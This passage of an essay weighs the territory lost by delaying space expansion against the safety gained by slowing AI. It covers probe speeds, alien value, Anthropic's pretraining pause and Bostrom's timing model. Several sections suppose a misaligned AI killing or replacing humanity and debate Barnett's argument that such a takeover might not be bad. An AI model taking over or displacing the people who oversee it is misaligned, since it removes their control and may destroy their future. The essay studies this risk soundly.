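Better engines would add far more than that. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider small self-copying probes fired towards other galaxies by launchers near the Sun. A probe's top speed depends mainly on how it brakes on arrival. They assume half the speed of light for probes that brake with fission rockets, 80% with fusion and 99% with antimatter. If the probes coast after a single launch, they estimate that these speeds would bring 116 million, 762 million and 4.1 billion bright galaxies within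 reach. Switching from fission to fusion therefore multiplies the number by more than six. A lone civilization would lose only about 20% of its reachable territory by waiting a billion years, so it would do better to wait for fusion even if that took so long. Rivals reduce the benefit, but against a neighbour limited to half the speed of light, moving at 80% would still give us about 86% more volume.

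Hurrying now seems unlikely to make the eventual frontier faster. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take Mercury apart in 31 years to build solar collectors, and six hours of the Sun's output is then enough to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. Most of the technology doesn't exist yet, but if a civilization develops it, its top speed will depend on engines, energy and the damage that dust and radiation do to fast probes. A pause of a few years would delay the programme without changing any of these.

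Hanson and colleagues compare a frontier to an aeroplane rather than a thrown object. Colonists stop, develop local resources and use them for the next leg, so the frontier's speed depends on what they can do along the way and isn't settled by the first probes. They also expect competition to push civilizations towards a common speed. If everyone ends up close to the same physical limit, neither hurrying nor waiting would change a civilization's speed much.

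A group that starts more slowly can even arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sends a ship 200 light years at 83% of light speed, which takes 240 years. A second group can manage only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. It must gather resources for at least 7 years to win, but if it takes more than 40, the first group's lead is too great.

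A reader of *To reduce astronomical waste*, a post in favour of waiting to build faster probes, objected that people won't wait if others can launch first. Groups with different values would each want the nearby space for themselves. Sandberg thinks rational competitors might all hold back until their technology was mature, although the weaker ones would be tempted to launch early in secret. Competition is a reason to expect haste, but it mostly affects which humans get the territory. Humanity as a whole doesn't gain five million years' worth of galaxies when one group beats another by a decade.

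### What a galaxy is worth in alien hands

The third premise was that territory is worth less if aliens have it. Let *a* be the value of a galaxy in their hands, as a fraction of its value in ours, and let *s* be the share of our territory that they would fill if we went extinct. When we start late, the galaxies we lose go to aliens, so each one costs us 1 − *a*. Extinction loses all our territory, but aliens make use of a share *s* of it, so the cost per galaxy is 1 − *as*. The break-even rule becomes

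λT × (1 − a)/(1 − as) < Δp/(p + Δp).

If *a* is between 0 and 1, the extra factor is at most 1. Valuing aliens more highly makes extinction less bad, but it reduces the cost of delay by at least as large a proportion, so it can't be a reason to hurry. If *a* is greater than 1, losing territory to aliens is an improvement.

If aliens would do something terrible with their galaxies, *a* is negative and the factor rises above 1. But they would also take most of our territory if we went extinct, so the factor can never exceed 1/*s*.

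Maxime Riché estimates *s* at 84% in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, or 64% on more conservative assumptions. Both figures are close to the 70% that one SIA-based simulation gives. At these shares, even the worst aliens would multiply the loss from delay, relative to the loss from extinction, by only 1.2 to 1.6. The share that someone else would fill would be higher still if Earth could produce another spacefaring species after us.

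Riché's estimates assume that you count the effects of exact copies of yourself elsewhere in the universe, who will choose as you do. If you count only what your own choice causes, you should give most weight to worlds where we are alone, because our choice affects the most territory there. In those worlds *s* is close to zero and 1/*s* is very large. But few rivals are near enough to take anything from us, so the loss from delay falls to what it would be in an empty universe.

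People disagree widely about *a*. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson assumes that the universe will be full of complex creatures who choose to live, whatever happens to us. He thinks we control what our descendants experience before they meet aliens, and how much they influence the mixture of cultures afterwards. He wants us to become worth imitating, and arriving a year earlier does very little to help with that.

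Riché goes further and suggests that *a* may be close to 1. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes a series of contests between kinds of life, planets, species, regions and companies. Only the winners get to shape a spacefaring civilization, so such civilizations may resemble each other more than we imagine. Riché also argues that we know so little about what any of them would do that we should assume ours is average until we have strong evidence otherwise. The essay presents only the case for similarity, and I don't find it convincing as a guide to action, because people have some influence over what humanity does with its galaxies but none over what aliens do with theirs. But if *a* is 1 and *s* is 84%, extinction still loses 16% of the value, while delay loses nothing.

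Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, is much less optimistic about aliens. He guesses that a universe run by a randomly chosen alien species would be far better than an empty one but would lose a large part of what humans could achieve, partly because he thinks many advanced species may not be conscious. He would therefore care whether humans or aliens get a particular galaxy. He still thinks meeting aliens would be good for us, even though we would end up with less territory, and he expects trade rather than war. His view implies a small positive *a*, which leaves the cost of delay almost unchanged.

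*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects other guesses. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks aliens would plausibly be less compassionate than humans. But he adds that minds descended from ours might suffer in ways we would more readily recognize as suffering, which could make our expansion worse. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that our considered preferences probably depend on human culture and biology, so we should prefer that our descendants get the territory.

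The 1/*s* limit fails for one kind of catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI replaces us and expands in our place, keeping aliens out of our territory. Suppose the AI's use of that territory was worth nothing, while alien use was ten times as bad as ours is good. Losing a galaxy to aliens would then be 11 times as bad as losing it to the AI. A ten-year delay that cut the probability of such a takeover by one percentage point would still be worthwhile, unless we were within about 15,000 years of meeting the aliens.

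## What the comparison means for slowing AI

The loss rates so far describe delays in leaving Earth. They apply to slowing AI only if doing so delays expansion by about as long. This is plausible if only very advanced AI could design and build intergalactic probes any time soon, because every later step would then depend on it. The loss would be smaller if something else limits how soon expansion can start, such as the time needed to take Mercury apart for solar collectors, or if other developers continue developing AI during the pause. If a pause became permanent and nobody ever left Earth, that would be an existential catastrophe, so its probability belongs in Δp and not in λT.

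### Six weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the AI company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend.

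Suppose slowing AI delays expansion by six weeks. At a loss rate of 3 × 10^-9 a year, which corresponds to meeting rivals in 488 million years, we lose about 3.5 parts in 10 billion of our territory. That territory would contain some 65,000 galaxies, so the loss is around two million stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. The delay is still worth accepting if it raises the chance of survival from 90% by slightly more than 3 in 10 billion.

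The real postponement is probably much shorter than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That reduces the loss to about two parts in 100 billion.

Other measures can delay AI by more than their stated length. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days. The 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, which would lose us about one part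 in a billion of our territory. Gould and Bostock consider this delay small, and explain that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even if superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately, a 14-year delay would lose only about four parts in 100 million.

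### Hurrying to be ready for aliens

Naudé argues for speeding up AI as a defence against alien civilizations, so showing that a delay would lose us little territory doesn't rebut his argument. He relies on the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, which holds that civilizations hide and strike first because none can be sure of a stranger's intentions.

Naudé illustrates this with a game between Earth and a neighbour. If Earth broadcasts a signal, the neighbour can reply, stay silent or attack. Replying and staying silent each have a payoff of zero, while attacking has a positive payoff because it removes a future threat, so the neighbour attacks. This result follows from the payoffs he chose, which include no penalty for attacking, although he grants elsewhere that an attacker might give away its own position.

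Naudé concludes that we may need advanced AI to detect and resist hostile aliens. But a slowdown would matter only if an attack came during the few years in which the slowdown left us unprepared. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's extension of the grabby aliens model, the chance of contact within 1,000 years is negligible.

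Those estimates cover civilizations that expand, but the inhabitants of a dark forest might stay at home. Distance makes an early attack from them unlikely too. Naudé cites an estimate of 36 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way, which would typically put the nearest one thousands of light years away. Humans have been broadcasting for little more than a century, so our signals won't reach it for thousands of years, and an attack would take at least as long to come back. Aliens who search for living planets could have noticed Earth hundreds of millions of years ago, and they have no special reason to strike in the next decade.

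Naudé's advice is also in tension with itself, since he wants humanity to expand into the galaxy but avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. He fears alien AI partly because nobody could align it with human interests, but he acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had solved that problem for our own AI either. Rushing AI development would bring on the danger from our own AI sooner to guard against a much more remote danger from alien AI.

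### If an AI inherits the galaxies

Matthew Barnett, who opposes pausing AI, argues that Bostrom's reasoning about astronomical waste doesn't carry over to AI takeover. His reason is that an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies humans could have reached, whereas an asteroid would leave them to aliens or to nobody. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no inherent reason to prefer a universe of humans to a universe of conscious AIs. Barnett suspects that many people who defend a slowdown on utilitarian grounds are really relying on a preference for the human species.

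The definition of existential risk allows this objection, because an AI built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life. Its takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if it wasted most of the future's potential.

Let *b* be the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-guided one, and let Δp now be the reduction in the probability of takeover. Slowing AI pays when, approximately,

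Δp(1 − b) > λT.

For a ten-year delay that cuts the probability by one percentage point, the left side is 0.01 × (1 − *b*) and the right side is 3 × 10^-8. The lost territory would outweigh the reduction only if *b* were above about 0.999997. Even if *b* were 0.99, the same reduction would make up for the territory lost in about 33,000 years of delay.

Barnett's stronger point is that we may not know whether *b* is below 1 or whether delay would improve AI values. If *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its expected value is 1, and preventing a takeover gains nothing on average. Delay could also change *b*. With a 10% chance of takeover, a ten-year delay that raised *b* by one part in a million would add 10^-7 to the expected value of the future, more than three times the value of the territory lost. A delay that lowered *b* by the same amount would reduce the expected value by 10^-7. Barnett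 thinks advocates of delay have offered little evidence about whether *b* is below 1 or whether delay would raise or lower it.

One commenter replied that equal value is itself a strong claim, and that calling doubts about it speciesist doesn't shift the burden of proof. Another argued that we share genes and culture with the next generation of humans, so their values will probably be much closer to ours than an AI's would be. Barnett answered that people will choose how to train future AIs and will use human data, so these AIs won't be random minds. They also disagreed about whether AIs will matter morally. Barnett expects economic pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, but it is an open question whether such preferences are enough.

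Uncertainty about *b* favours waiting more than Barnett allows. If we learn that AIs would make better use of the galaxies than we would, we can still hand them over, whereas nobody could reverse a takeover that turned out badly. Spending ten years finding out would lose us almost no territory. This advantage depends on people learning something in those ten years and acting on it.

### Does slowing AI lower the total risk?

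Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk supports slowing AI only if a slowdown lowers total existential risk, including the risks people face during the delay.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of deploying a powerful AI against other dangers in the meantime. Waiting another year helps if that year's safety work raises the chance of a safe deployment by more than the year's other dangers lower the chance of reaching it. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait must cut AI risk by about one percentage point to break even. One percent is more than 300,000 times the share of territory lost by waiting ten years. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a deployment risk of a few percent.

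The main argument for slowing AI is that safety work takes time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Their support is notable because a slowdown could hurt their employers, but they asked only for the option to slow down, and the statement doesn't estimate how much a slowdown would reduce risk.

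People who want to slow AI disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

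The value of a delay also depends on how developers use it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. A six-week pause with more people working on safety could reduce risk more than the pause alone.

Slowing could increase risk if less careful developers take the lead. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waits longer than that margin loses its lead. For this reason, Lifland wants an early pause to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

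Bostrom describes many other ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, which would push AI towards destructive uses. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might discredit a later, more useful one. Some of these problems have remedies, such as extending the pause to chips and algorithms, but that would require more intrusive enforcement.

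Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing to work on safety. This needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but at present it could last only months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it is also more likely to go on too long. An international ban could stop work from moving to other countries, but for the same reason it is the most likely to become permanent.

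The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether a long slowdown would lower the total risk. Nobody has tried one, so the evidence is mostly forecasts and informed opinion. But even slightly uneven odds matter more than the lost territory. If someone thinks a ten-year slowdown has a 51% chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by as much, the expected reduction in risk is 0.02 percentage points, more than 6,000 times the loss from starting late.

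### The people alive now

Slowing AI could also lead to more deaths among people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. These deaths are a small part of what is at stake for a total utilitarian, but they matter far more on a person-affecting view, on which failing to create happy people is no loss.

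Bostrom discussed this view in 2003. If nobody alive today would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. That would be a disaster, but on a scale comparable to poverty and disease. If some people alive today might survive to enjoy enormously long lives, speed matters as well as safety, because faster progress would let more people survive until such lives are possible.

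In Barnett's example, a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of everyone alive. If AI would have saved them, the pause would harm existing people far more than the one-percentage-point reduction in risk would help them. Measured by lost territory, however, the same reduction in risk far outweighs a ten-year delay. Barnett's calculation assumes that the cures would arrive immediately and reach everyone.

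Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this trade-off into a model. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

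(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That version compares launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom gives people a constant death rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe at launch, P, starts at some initial level and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work continues. The expected number of years a person has left, if launch comes at time t, is

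(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁.

The first term counts the years before launch. The second is the chance of living until launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The table gives the waits that maximize the total.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
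| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launch is short when safety work is very fast, because most of the risk is soon removed, and often zero when it is very slow, because too many people would die while the risk barely fell. Discounting future years at 3% makes some waits much longer. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years, but it returns to zero if life after launch is also twice as good as life now.

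Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

Assuming a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.76%. Average remaining life is around 40 years because most people will die in old age. At an initial risk of 20%, under Bostrom's formula, waiting is better only while the risk is falling by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. With the actual death rate, that threshold drops to about 0.5 points. If the risk falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months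 to roughly a decade.

Even at the lower death rate, a year's delay deprives existing people of a far larger share of what they stand to gain than the share of territory it takes from humanity. If Anthropic's delay postpones superintelligence by two or three days, and superintelligence would have prevented every death, about 425,000 people die who could have lived. That is 5 in every 100,000 people alive, so on a person-affecting view the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 in 100,000 to make up for those deaths. This is roughly 2.5 million times the reduction needed to make up for the lost territory.

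Bostrom's critics mostly attack the ethical premise. One commenter objected that people want things the model doesn't count, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A defender of the paper replied that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

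Bostrom sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible moral outlook and does not claim that it is correct. He leaves the question of which timing would minimise existential risk for later work. He also acknowledges that existing people have conflicting interests. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not live to see a later one, while the young have more time to wait for the risk to fall.
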